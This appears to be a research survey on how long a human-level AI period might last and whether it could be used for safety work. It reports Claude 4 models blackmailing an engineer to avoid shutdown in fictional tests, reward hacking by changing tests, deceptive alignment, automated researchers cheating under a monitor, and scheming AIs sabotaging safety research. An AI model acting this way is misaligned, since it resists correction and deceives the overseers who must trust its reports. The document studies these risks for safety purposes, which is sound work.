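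The amount of code people write with AI is a weaker measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers were adding eight times as much code a day by the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, nevertheless estimates that coding agents alone make Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. Some of his colleagues disagree with this estimate, which assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

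OpenAI reported similar progress in September, when it announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, and OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than its figures for code and experiments suggest, because research has many other bottlenecks.

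These abilities are uneven. In OpenAI's November follow-up, its agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). They handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. Better agents will probably close some of these gaps. Until they do, how fast a research project goes depends heavily on the parts people still have to do.

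### From a doubled pace to a runaway one

AI that doubles the pace of progress must speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) works out how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but wasn't involved in its assessment.

A model's capabilities depend on training compute and on how efficiently the software uses it. Let $g_c$ be the growth rate of training compute and $g_s$ the growth rate of software efficiency, so that effective compute grows at $g_c+g_s$. If the total rate doubles while $g_c$ stays the same, software has to improve faster by a factor of

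$$\frac{2(g_c+g_s)-g_c}{g_s} = 2+\frac{g_c}{g_s}$$

If software and compute used to contribute equally, software must now be improving three times as fast as before. If software contributed two thirds, it must be improving 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of about 2 to 3 because AI may not be responsible for the whole acceleration.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labor and experiments matter about equally and that computing power for experiments hasn't grown any faster than before. In the simple economic model she uses, research output then rises with the square root of labor, so making software progress 2 to 3 times as fast requires 4 to 9 times as much labor. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner when they work faster, so the labor required rises over time. She roughly estimates that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about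 ten times as fast, while Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times.

The speed-up matters because it could compound. Suppose the first generation of AI takes a year and each one after it takes half as long as the one before. However many generations there are, they take less than two years in total. Genewein and colleagues call this hyperbolic growth. They note that real systems run into limits long before growth becomes infinite, but nobody knows where the limits are for AI research. If ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them, each generation will take longer than the last.

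Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Cotra says that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation is naive because it starts from a rate that might really be 1.3 and assumes that no new bottleneck appears.

Patel reached a similar view in November 2026. Earlier that year, he had thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He thinks automated research would then produce so much progress in a year that AI would match the best experts in every field by 2030, and perhaps as early as 2027.

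His main argument is that AI research suits current models even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand things, so a machine that settles thousands of unimportant conjectures gives them only part of what they want. AI companies mostly want to know which training recipe works, so they would use thousands of small improvements that nobody understands. Many advances also come from combining known ideas. Patel reports that Sholto Douglas, the Anthropic researcher, has worked out how people could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

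This is a good reason to expect AI to find many improvements. But a computer can check a proof with little computation, while testing a training recipe may take a large training run, because a recipe that works on a small model can fail on a big one. AI research therefore lacks one of the advantages that let models improve so fast at mathematics. Patel's forecast is also about AI that matches the best expert in each field, which is below the standard that Genewein and colleagues set for superintelligence. If he is right, some of the human-level period could still remain in 2030, although the remainder would probably be short with AI researchers that good.

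Researchers at other companies are less sure that the acceleration will run away. In a discussion published by Patel, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), John Schulman of Thinking Machines describes a cycle in which a new model amazes people, then begins to seem dumb after about a month of use. Models have worse judgment than people and can't check their own work well enough, which slows research however much code they write. Schulman thinks the cycle may repeat more times than people expect. Beren Millidge of Zyphra can imagine AI becoming extremely good at everything developers benchmark while still falling short in the real world, but he considers this unlikely because RL already generalizes to some extent.

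### Practice that a data center can't supply

Tom Reed thinks that even fully automating AI research wouldn't produce superintelligence quickly. In *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026), published six months before Patel's forecast, he argues that getting good at most things takes practice, and that AI companies lack the data their models would need for that practice. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

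Reed argues that most tasks have no data of the right kind at all, which would be a problem even if automated researchers invented algorithms that learn from much less data. A model can learn programming from finished code, but people who raise money for a company or negotiate with a hostile government leave behind descriptions and advice. Reed compares learning from these to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games.

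He also doubts that simulations could fill the gap. Researchers in a sealed data center couldn't tell whether a simulated election campaign had made their model better at winning a real one. Even in programming, he notes, human maintainers would reject almost half the solutions that automatic graders accept on a popular benchmark. For products and services, part of the information doesn't exist until real customers choose what to buy. He concludes that AI will have to learn most fields by working in them, and that this will be slow and expensive.

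Reed wrote before the autumn's mathematical results, but they are only weak evidence against his argument, because proofs are another case in which the written text is the whole of the work. His argument also fits the Epoch AI tests, where models did better at coding than at tasks that need judgment. It gives a plausible reason why the human-level period could be long even if AI research becomes fully automated, since the timing of superintelligence depends on the fields where AI improves most slowly.

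The argument is weaker if AI learns to learn on the job. A new employee has never practiced at that company either, but still becomes useful within months. If thousands of copies worked in different companies and shared what they learned, they could collect a lot of experience in a year. Reed replies that researchers would need a varied set of real problems to develop such a learning algorithm. That may be true, but AI companies already have many customers who bring them real problems, so they may not need decades to develop one, even if they need broad access to the economy.

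### A new learning algorithm

Byrnes expects the period to end differently, when someone replaces language models with an algorithm more like the one in the human brain. He estimates that getting from that algorithm's first impressive results to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years. *Foom & Doom 1* estimates the calendar time for this step at 0 to 2 years.

The human-level period could last a long time and still end abruptly, because Byrnes's estimate covers only the time from the new algorithm's first impressive results to superintelligence, not the wait for those results. In 2025 he guessed, without much confidence in the numbers, that general AI of the kind he has in mind was probably 5 to 25 years away. Suppose imitation produces human-level AI in 2028 and the new algorithm gives its first impressive results in 2040. On his estimate, superintelligence would arrive between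 2040 and 2042, so the human-level period would last 12 to 14 years. For the first 12 of those years, work on the new algorithm would look like a minor research topic.

Byrnes has several reasons to expect a short step. The human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, has a fairly uniform structure, and the instructions for building a brain fit into a small genome. Yet people with this one brain design invented farming, science and computers. He infers that intelligence has a fairly simple core. Language models got to useful work quickly because they copy people, but the new algorithm would have to learn almost from nothing, as AlphaZero did. Any obstacle that could stop it short of superintelligence would probably stop it before it did any useful work. Once it did, developers could give it more simulated neurons, run it faster and copy it.

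He also expects the new algorithm to need very little computing power. He guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train and run a human-level AI at human speed, and that developers who used more chips could finish the training in a couple of weeks. If so, training wouldn't slow the step down much.

Critics reply that easy improvements should arrive before the algorithm reaches human level. If it is easy to run an algorithm faster or in more copies, developers will do so while it is still weak, to make up for its other faults. By the time it reaches human level, they will have used up those gains, and further progress will depend on whatever is slow to improve. Byrnes accepts the logic but can't think of anything that would hold the algorithm back for hundreds of person-years after it had begun to look impressive.

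An accumulation of small improvements might end the human-level period. Genewein and colleagues attribute most gains in machine learning's algorithmic efficiency to many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs. A first version of a brain-like algorithm might likewise work badly until engineers had found hundreds of fixes. Byrnes thinks this pattern comes from language models' dependence on huge amounts of data and computing power, and wouldn't apply to a brain-like algorithm. He adds that neuroscientists have published about 100,000 papers on how the brain works, so developers could look up its tricks if they got stuck.

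The brain shows that a better algorithm exists. It is much weaker evidence about how many person-years it would take to turn a promising version into an excellent one, because evolution didn't leave a record of research effort. The range of 0 to 30 person-years mainly suggests that this step could be very short, and the critics' reasons make it at least as plausible that it would take several years.

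Byrnes also answers the objection that someone would already have found such a powerful algorithm if it existed. He points out that people sometimes overlook valuable ideas for a long time, such as wheels on suitcases, and that the Riemann hypothesis remained unsolved despite a million-dollar prize. Alpöge has since proved the hypothesis with the help of Claude models. Byrnes expects language models to be only a helpful tool in the search for the new algorithm, like a code editor or a search engine, but the recent proofs and METR's findings suggest that they could contribute much more. That would shorten the wait for the algorithm even if it didn't change the step.

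### A worked estimate

These forecasts are sensitive to how much AI adds to the research workforce. Suppose 10,000 person-years of research remain between human-level AI and superintelligence, and 2,000 people are doing it. They would take 5 years. AI equivalent to 20,000 more researchers would make the workforce 11 times as large and, if the work divided up perfectly, cut the time to about five and a half months.

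Some research time is hard to shorten, however, such as waiting for a training run to finish. Let $f$ be the share of the original 5 years that goes to experiments nobody can speed up. The total time in years is then

$$T = 5\left(f+\frac{1-f}{11}\right)$$

| Share of time that nobody can shorten | Time with the AI researchers | Time with unlimited AI researchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5.5 months | Almost none |
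| 10% | 11 months | 6 months |
| 50% | 2.7 years | 2.5 years |
| 90% | 4.5 years | 4.5 years |

If half the time is fixed, even unlimited researchers can at most double the pace, and the first 20,000 provide most of that gain. Cotra's model allows a larger speedup because researchers can partly make up for scarce experiments by designing them better. In her model, research speed grows with the square root of labor, so 11 times as much labor makes research about 3.3 times as fast, and the work takes about a year and a half. A hundred times as much labor would cut it to six months.

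Her reading of the Anthropic data fits the second model somewhat better. If Anthropic's software is improving 2 to 3 times as fast as before, at most half of the research time is fixed, and probably less. But the data also fit a smaller speed-up, and the fixed share may grow as AI takes over everything else.

The amount of remaining research is even less certain. Byrnes notes that *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, assumes that millions of person-years separate early general AI from superintelligence. At a constant 22,000 researchers, one million person-years would take 45 years. If the number of AI researchers grew tenfold a year, in line with effective compute, the same work would take about two years, and ten million person-years would take about three. With growth that fast, the amount of work matters much less than how long each experiment takes and whether a developer chooses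 to pause.

All of these figures are based on treating an AI as equivalent to some number of human researchers. That makes sense for writing code and running experiments. But if the only thing missing is a single new idea, and imitators can't form ideas of that kind, then adding 20,000 imitators would free people to look for it but might not lead to the discovery much sooner.

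## Whether the period could be used for safety research and deployment

Premise 5 is that the human-level period would be long enough and safe enough to use. Its safety depends partly on how AI reached that level. Current systems learn both by imitating people and from rewards. Imitation should make an AI behave much as people do, while learning from rewards may lead it to do whatever earned rewards in training.

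### The case that imitators are safe

Cohen and Hutter argue that an AI that took total control of humanity and then let everyone die would be a terrible imitation of a person, because nobody has ever gained such control and very few people who did would let everyone die. Training makes an imitator harder to tell apart from people, so better training should make this outcome less likely. They then answer six arguments that something would go wrong anyway.

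One of these comes from the AI researcher David Krueger. To copy human decisions well, an imitator has to learn how people plan. Human planning is limited by habits, blind spots and scruples that take a long time to describe. Doing whatever works best is simpler to describe, so a learner biased toward simple explanations might learn that instead. It would then plan without those limits, and for many goals the most reliable plan starts with taking control.

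Cohen and Hutter reply that the learner has to explain all its data. People spend hours on the wording of a paper, but nobody has taken over the world to make sure a paper was good. The hypothesis that people plan without limits makes wrong predictions throughout the data, so a good learner would reject it.

In an online exchange with Cohen, Krueger answered that neural networks may learn in jumps, first learning to plan in general and only later learning the human limits on planning. The network would then plan without those limits for part of its training. That would be dangerous only if the network could act during that time or never learned some of the limits. The second possibility seems more worrying, because the data show human restraint only in situations people have been in.

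Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a model that can predict a person's planning must be able to plan. Cohen and Hutter reply that a planner only turns a goal, a list of possible actions and a model of their effects into a plan. If a model works out how a manager would order computers by email, someone still has to send the emails. This reply was stronger when language models only wrote text. An AI agent can send the emails itself, so its safety depends on whether it acts as a decent person would.

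Cohen and Hutter also consider deceptive alignment in imitators, a danger that Evan Hubinger and colleagues described. Part of the network might have its own goals, predict people accurately during training so that training leaves it unchanged, and pursue those goals after release. Cohen and Hutter answer that such a part would have no reason to believe that the world continues after its current computation ends. They also argue that its only job during training would be to approve the output of whatever part really models people. Since a rock could do that job, they say, training would probably replace the deceptive part with something more useful. They are less sure of this second argument because it depends on the network's design.

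These replies make it unlikely that a very good imitator would cause extinction, but they don't show that it would be safe in every way that matters for deployment. People lie and panic, and critics of Cohen's proposals worry about how people, and therefore their imitators, would behave in extreme situations. An imitator running as ten thousand copies at ten times human speed would be in an extreme situation from the start.

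### Which comes first, dangerous goals or superhuman skill

Yudkowsky argued that enough training on human thoughts produces a powerful optimizer (a system that searches for ways to achieve a goal) that works out how to imitate them. Paul Christiano, who helped develop RL from human feedback, replied that the safety of imitators depends on whether an optimizer with the wrong goals appears before or after superhuman behavior.

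He distinguished two ways imitation and optimization can go together. A model might pursue goals because it is copying people who pursue goals, or it might copy people because that serves a goal of its own. Kosoy came to worry about the second case. Real systems could be a mixture of the two.

Christiano thought the language models of the time were clearly closer to the first kind. It was much easier to get them to plan by having them imitate a person who was planning than by giving them a prediction problem that only planning could solve. Each time a stronger model still worked this way, he took it as weak evidence that the change would come late. He also counted a fast copy of an ordinary person as superhuman, so an imitator could become very useful without thinking better than people.

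Kosoy expected the change to come before AI could reason well enough to infer facts about human brains from its knowledge of the wider world, such as how evolution shaped them. She couldn't turn this into a concrete milestone, so it is hard to say how close current models are. Whether imitation alone would eventually produce an optimizer also matters less in practice now, because developers use RL to train models directly to achieve goals.

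### How reward wears away copied habits

Steven Byrnes illustrates the effect of RL with Pac-Man. Suppose an AI learns the game by copying people who are all kind to the ghosts, then trains by RL with the score as its reward. It will soon stop being kind, because eating ghosts earns points.

The formula for RL with a penalty for straying from the starting model shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the imitator spares a ghost 99% of the time, eating the ghost adds 1 to the reward, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The best policy multiplies the odds of eating the ghost by about 22,000, so it spares the ghost only about once in 220 chances. A habit that doesn't affect the reward keeps its old odds. The formula describes the ideal result, and training a real network can have side effects, but it suggests that the good habits most at risk are those that reduce reward.

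Byrnes criticized a plan to build safe AI entirely out of imitators. He thinks imitators can't learn continually as people do, so someone would have to add another learning process, and the argument that imitators are safe would no longer apply to the resulting system. The plan's author replied that he wanted to improve the imitation so that it also copied how people learn, without adding another objective. That answer works only if imitators can learn this way, which Byrnes denies.

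Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, give a reason to doubt that a high penalty for straying from the imitator would solve the problem. In a new situation, an imitator can't predict with certainty what the person would do, so it must assign some probability to actions the person would never take. RL can find those actions and make them common. The penalty may stay small because it measures the distance from the imitator, which also assigns those actions some probability.

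Their proof uses the ideal imitator mentioned earlier, Solomonoff induction, which halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. Take any program that predicts the person well. Now add a clause telling it to choose whatever earns the most reward once some event $E$ has happened. If $E$ has never happened, the new program fits the data just as well as the old one. If the clause is $\Delta$ bits long, the new program has $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the old one. When $E$ finally happens, the imitator therefore gives the reward-seeking policy $\pi$ roughly that share of its probability, and

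$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\text{imitator}) \lesssim \Delta \text{ bits}$$

This limit covers everything the agent does from then on. If the clause takes 200 bits, an agent can abandon human behavior permanently and use only about 200 bits of the limit. Over a million actions, that is 0.0002 bits per action. More training data helps very little, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving car companies, which keep running into new road conditions despite their enormous datasets.

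Nobody can build the ideal imitator, so the experiment used Mixtral, an open language model, in its place. An RL agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, the base model wrote the student's, and the agent earned more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. The experiment set a hard limit on the KL divergence for the whole conversation instead of using the usual penalty.

With the looser limit, about 29 bits, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the scoring program counted as neutral, and continuing the silence used almost none of the limit. With a limit half as large, the agent stayed silent only some of the time. GPT-3.5 judged the original model's teaching better in 89% of comparisons with the agent under the looser limit and 85% with the agent under the tighter one.

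The experiment showed that RL can lead a model into a simple, inhuman pattern despite a fairly tight limit on how far it can move from the original model. But a silent teacher is far from a catastrophe, and the experiment didn't test the claim that plans for maximizing reward tend to be simple. The repeated resets that Huang and colleagues propose for getting RL past a stall would further weaken the tie to the original model, since after each reset the distance is measured from a model that has already changed.

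Cohen and colleagues suggest a more cautious imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis gives it. If the person would never delete the backups under one plausible hypothesis, the imitator gives that action a probability of zero, and RL can't raise it under any finite limit. When the hypotheses disagree, the probabilities add up to less than 1, and the AI asks a person for help with the remaining probability. In theory these requests become rare. Nobody yet knows how to build such an imitator efficiently. Cohen and colleagues expect it to allow performance somewhat above the human level, though perhaps not the best possible. That would be enough for the work people want done in a human-level period.

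### Evidence from 2026

Reward hacking means earning a reward in a way its designers didn't intend, such as changing a test so that faulty code passes. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats it as a systemic problem in large models rather than a collection of separate bugs, partly because these models can reason about how developers evaluate them.

But imitation can also cause bad behavior. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid a shutdown. They concluded that the main cause was a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, rather than training that rewarded similar behavior. When the model had to act as an agent, it seems to have treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and done what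 AIs in such stories do. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in a similar test when the AI in the scenario had a different name.

This complicates Cohen and Hutter's dismissal of a related worry, that an imitator might play the villain in a story about superintelligence. They say this is unlikely unless someone sets up such a story, and that a human author couldn't write a plan that would really conquer the world. The second point still holds, but a human author can easily write a convincing blackmail letter, so an imitator of human writing could do serious harm without being able to take over.

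Kutasov and colleagues then compared ways to fix the problem. The table below gives Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misconduct across three tests, which tempted it to commit blackmail, carry out sabotage and frame someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Rate of misconduct |
| --- | --- |
| None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | 3% |
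| About three times as many of those examples | 1% |
| Examples of an AI advising people on their own ethical dilemmas | 1% |

The advice examples used only 3 million tokens, compared with about 85 million for the largest set of temptations, and produced a better result in a broader audit. In other experiments, training on documents about Claude's intended character and on stories of AIs behaving well also reduced misconduct. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that such documents can determine what a model learns from later training. Two models given identical alignment fine-tuning, which teaches a model to behave as its developer wants, adopted different values if they had first trained on different documents.

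Imitation can teach good behavior that carries over to new situations, and Kutasov and colleagues found that the improvements lasted through later RL. However, that RL rewarded harmless behavior, whereas the reward in the Pac-Man case favors giving up a good habit. Kutasov and colleagues don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that encourage cheating.

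Heavy RL may therefore make models good enough to do research and also make them harder to trust. Cohen and Hutter's argument doesn't apply to such models. They think long-term planning agents trained by RL pose a serious risk of extinction and that governments should restrict them. The risk probably varies with the task. Rewarding a model for a proof that Lean accepts leaves little room for harm, while rewarding it for a company's profits over a year encourages anything that raises profits, including fraud. Safety research will often be more like the second case, because its projects are long and no program can fully check the results.

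### Doing safety research with little RL

Some researchers hoped to avoid this conflict by automating safety research before AI needed much RL. In an online discussion when Claude 3 was among the best models, one participant argued that imitation would remain the most efficient way to add abilities until AI was very close to human level, and that a little RL could then close the gap. The model would make up for its weaknesses by writing out its reasoning, splitting up tasks, using tools and voting among several answers, all of which people can inspect.

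The participant gave this approach a better than 90% chance of making human safety researchers obsolete, if AI companies were cautious and weren't racing each other. Riskier kinds of training would matter less after that, because AI would already be doing the research needed to handle them. Another participant agreed that the risks would matter less in that case, but cited AlphaStar as a case where a little RL had not been enough, and thought much of the danger came from long reasoning that people can't read.

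Developers have since made RL a much larger part of training, as Cursor did with its coding model. The original proposal required light RL, so its safety argument doesn't cover current frontier models. But part of the proposal may still be useful, because if models keep writing their reasoning in a readable form, a monitor can catch some of the bad behavior that heavier RL produces.

### Using AI to make AI safer

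*AI for AI safety*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, describes two feedback loops. In the capabilities loop, better AI speeds up research on making AI more capable. In the safety loop, AI that is already safe enough to use helps people make the next AI safe, estimate its risks and slow development when necessary. Carlsmith wants the safety loop to outpace the capabilities loop or hold it back.

Carlsmith calls the best time for this work the "sweet spot," when AI is capable enough to improve safety greatly but can't take control of the world, given the precautions people have taken. He doesn't claim that such a time will come, or that it will last long.

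The sweet spot may not coincide with the human-level period. Because AI's abilities are so uneven, an AI could become dangerously good at hacking while still worse than an ordinary office worker at most jobs. The sweet spot would then end before the human-level period began. It could also start early if AI became very good at safety research while still weak at many other things. One commenter on Carlsmith's essay also criticized treating capability as a single quantity, calling it an obvious oversimplification.

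Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* suggests aiming first for an AI that can safely do all alignment research as well as the top human experts. Building one should be no harder than building a safe superintelligence, because a safe superintelligence could do the research too. If people succeeded, copies of the AI could do much of the remaining work faster than people.

He mentions imitation as one route. Suppose a developer trains an AI on the work of a leading researcher, Bob, until it reliably produces work like Bob's. If tests showed that it kept behaving like Bob in unfamiliar areas, people could trust its research about as much as they trust his, even when they couldn't check it. But alignment is a young field with few experts, so this approach faces the same shortage of data that Kosoy expected to limit imitators of AI researchers.

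### Research that nobody can easily check

Carlsmith distinguishes kinds of research by how people judge them. In some research, people can measure progress with a number, such as a model's error in predicting text. Ordinary science also requires judgment about which experiments to run and what they mean, but experiments eventually settle many disagreements. In what he calls conceptual research, people can only think and argue, as they do in much of philosophy. He thinks people have a good record of judging ordinary science but a weak one for conceptual research.

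Alignment research includes measurement, such as finding how often a model deceives its users, and ordinary science, such as finding out how deception arises. It also includes conceptual work, which may be needed to decide whether a plan for controlling superintelligence would work, since nobody can test the plan on a superintelligence beforehand. If an AI produced a convincing but mistaken plan, experts might argue about it for years without finding the flaw.

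Carlsmith proposes automating the experimental work first. AI researchers could run many experiments on methods for checking AI output, such as having models debate each other or dividing a hard judgment into smaller ones. People could then use the best methods to judge conceptual research. This order is sensible but may not be enough. He acknowledges that a crowd of untrained people probably couldn't judge new work in string theory, even if the job were divided into small pieces and AIs argued both sides.

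An AI that secretly wanted power would make this harder, because it would have a reason to sabotage safety research while doing honest work on capabilities. Carlsmith would rather detect or prevent such scheming, or use AIs without long-term goals of their own. If all that failed, people might still use a scheming AI for research they could check very thoroughly, but he calls this dangerous and says it should be temporary.

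### What automated safety researchers can already do

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes an experiment in which Claude did research that is easy to score. Claude searched the literature, proposed training methods and tested them on models that showed one of ten faults, including deception and flattery. Its methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect benchmark score, depending on the fault. The best methods also worked on tests Claude hadn't seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

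On deception, Claude covered 85% of the distance on average, while proposals from six experienced safety researchers averaged 20%. The setup favored Claude, because it made more than 150 attempts in one run, whereas the researchers had up to eight hours and couldn't revise their proposals after seeing the results. Claude's best method beat the best human proposal by only 20%, so much of the difference in averages probably came from the weaker human proposals.

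In a more direct test of whether AI can align a more capable successor, Anthropic asked Claude Sonnet 5 to fix an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 methods and closed 65% of the gap between the early version's score and a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Its best method needed only about 2,000 training examples.

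This is encouraging evidence about research with a clear score, but weaker evidence about the conceptual work that worries Carlsmith, because Claude mostly improved methods that people had already published. For flattery, 98% of its proposals used the same published technique. Anthropic also didn't test whether the improvements would last through extensive RL on other tasks, and they might wear off in the way Byrnes fears.

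A monitor found that the automated researchers had tried to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts, or 2.4%. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most attempts, because they still tend to show up in Opus 4.8's written reasoning, but it warns that this may not be true of future models. Even a low rate could matter if the cheating were concentrated in the few experiments used to decide whether a new model is safe to release.

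### The pull toward capabilities

AI companies could use the same automated researchers to make AI more capable. Carlsmith worries that companies will invest too little in safety, and that AI may be able to automate capabilities research much earlier than safety research.

AI could leave people less prepared for superintelligence even if it made every safety researcher more productive, because it could speed up capabilities research more. Suppose superintelligence is six years away at the pace of research without AI. If AI makes capabilities research three times as fast, superintelligence arrives in two years. If AI makes safety research only 1.5 times as fast, people would do three years' worth of safety work in that time, half of what they would have done without AI. In general, AI multiplies the amount of safety work done before superintelligence by $b/a$, where $b$ is the speed-up in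 safety research and $a$ is the speed-up in capabilities research.

A real imitation plateau would be valuable because it could make $a$ small. If capabilities research were stuck for lack of a new idea, adding AI researchers would barely speed it up, but they could still run safety experiments on existing models. However, if imitators couldn't form the new concepts needed for superintelligence, they might also fail to form the concepts needed to control it. Their best safety work would then be experiments on systems much like themselves, and researchers would still have to find out whether the results applied to a superintelligence built differently.

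Commercial incentives sometimes favor safety. Companies want AI that doesn't cheat on coding tasks or flatter its users into bad decisions, so Carlsmith expects them to put a lot of effort into evaluating AI work. He is less confident that they will solve the problems specific to conceptual research, or solve them early enough.

### Deploying AI gradually

The period could also give the rest of society time to prepare. Carlsmith suggests using AI to find and fix security holes, watch for AIs that have escaped their developers' control, detect attempts to manipulate people, and develop faster diagnostic tests and vaccines against engineered diseases. AI might also help rival countries negotiate agreements and check that both sides are keeping them. People would need to be able to trust the AI with each particular task, but they wouldn't need to solve alignment first.

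Many institutions adapt slowly. A hospital might spend two years testing a diagnostic system, and the results are most useful if the systems on sale at the end still resemble the one it tested, as they would during a plateau. Falling prices would let small hospitals buy the system soon after large ones, and regulators would have time to see how systems failed before writing rules for them.

Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, thinks governments should require at least as much evidence of safety from the developers of dangerous AI as they do from nuclear power plants and airlines. An independent body would have to approve each step. He thinks a country is more likely to regulate its own companies this way than to reach an agreement with other countries, but he is still fairly pessimistic about domestic rules. Building an organization with enough expert inspectors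 would take time, which a long period of human-level AI could provide.

Deployment has drawbacks as well. Carlsmith notes that people could come to rely on AI and lose some of their understanding of how things work, even if the AI does what they ask. Deployment could also shorten the period. If Tom Reed is right that AI lacks practice at real jobs, putting it into millions of workplaces would give developers much of the experience they need to take it past the human level.

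### Periods that happen and periods people choose

A plateau caused by the limits of known methods would hold back every developer at once, so companies wouldn't have to trust their competitors and nobody would need to inspect data centers. But people wouldn't know how long the plateau would last. If a new algorithm ended it, as Byrnes expects, they might have little warning, and AI companies would have had years to build the computing power to run the algorithm.

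Developers who choose to delay know when the delay will start and can time it to be most useful, but they have to keep to it. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, describes what he calls "burning a lead." A company three months ahead can spend those months on safety without falling behind, but after that it has to move on or lose its lead. He thinks delays might do the most good in the sweet spot, when AI can help with the safety work. Waiting until then is risky, though, because companies that have raced to that point may not stop.

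Delay can be rational even when countries compete. Carlsmith gives an example of two countries deciding whether to rush to build superintelligence. The risk of extinction is 50% if your country gets there first, 60% if your rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Suppose that, if everyone survives, you value a world led by your country at 100, one led by your rival at 40 and a shared one at 70. Suppose also that you would win the race if you entered it. If extinction is worth 0, your expected value is 50 if you rush and 63 if neither country does, so you do better by holding back as long as your rival does too.

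| | Rival rushes | Rival holds back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| You rush | 50 | 50 |
| You hold back | 16 | 63 |

The numbers are your expected values. You should rush if your rival does, but hold back if your rival holds back. Each side therefore needs good reason to believe the other will wait, which is easier to arrange than getting both to act against their own interests. This result depends on both countries believing the risk is high. A government that put the risk from its own program at 5% would rush whatever its rival did.

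A delay by a single company gains much less time. Its safety researchers can do more work before its next model, but competitors can keep going, and Carlsmith notes that they would still pose the risks the company wanted to avoid. A company that dropped out of the race could still publish safety research for others to use, though it would fall behind. A delay long enough for courts, hospitals and regulators to adapt would have to include every leading developer and slow research as well as large training runs.

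Long delays are also risky. If developers keep improving their methods and adding chips while they hold back new models, the models they eventually release could be much more capable than anything people are used to. Carlsmith lists this among the ways restraint could do harm. A natural plateau could end in a similar jump if a new algorithm suddenly made use of all the computing power companies had built to run imitators.
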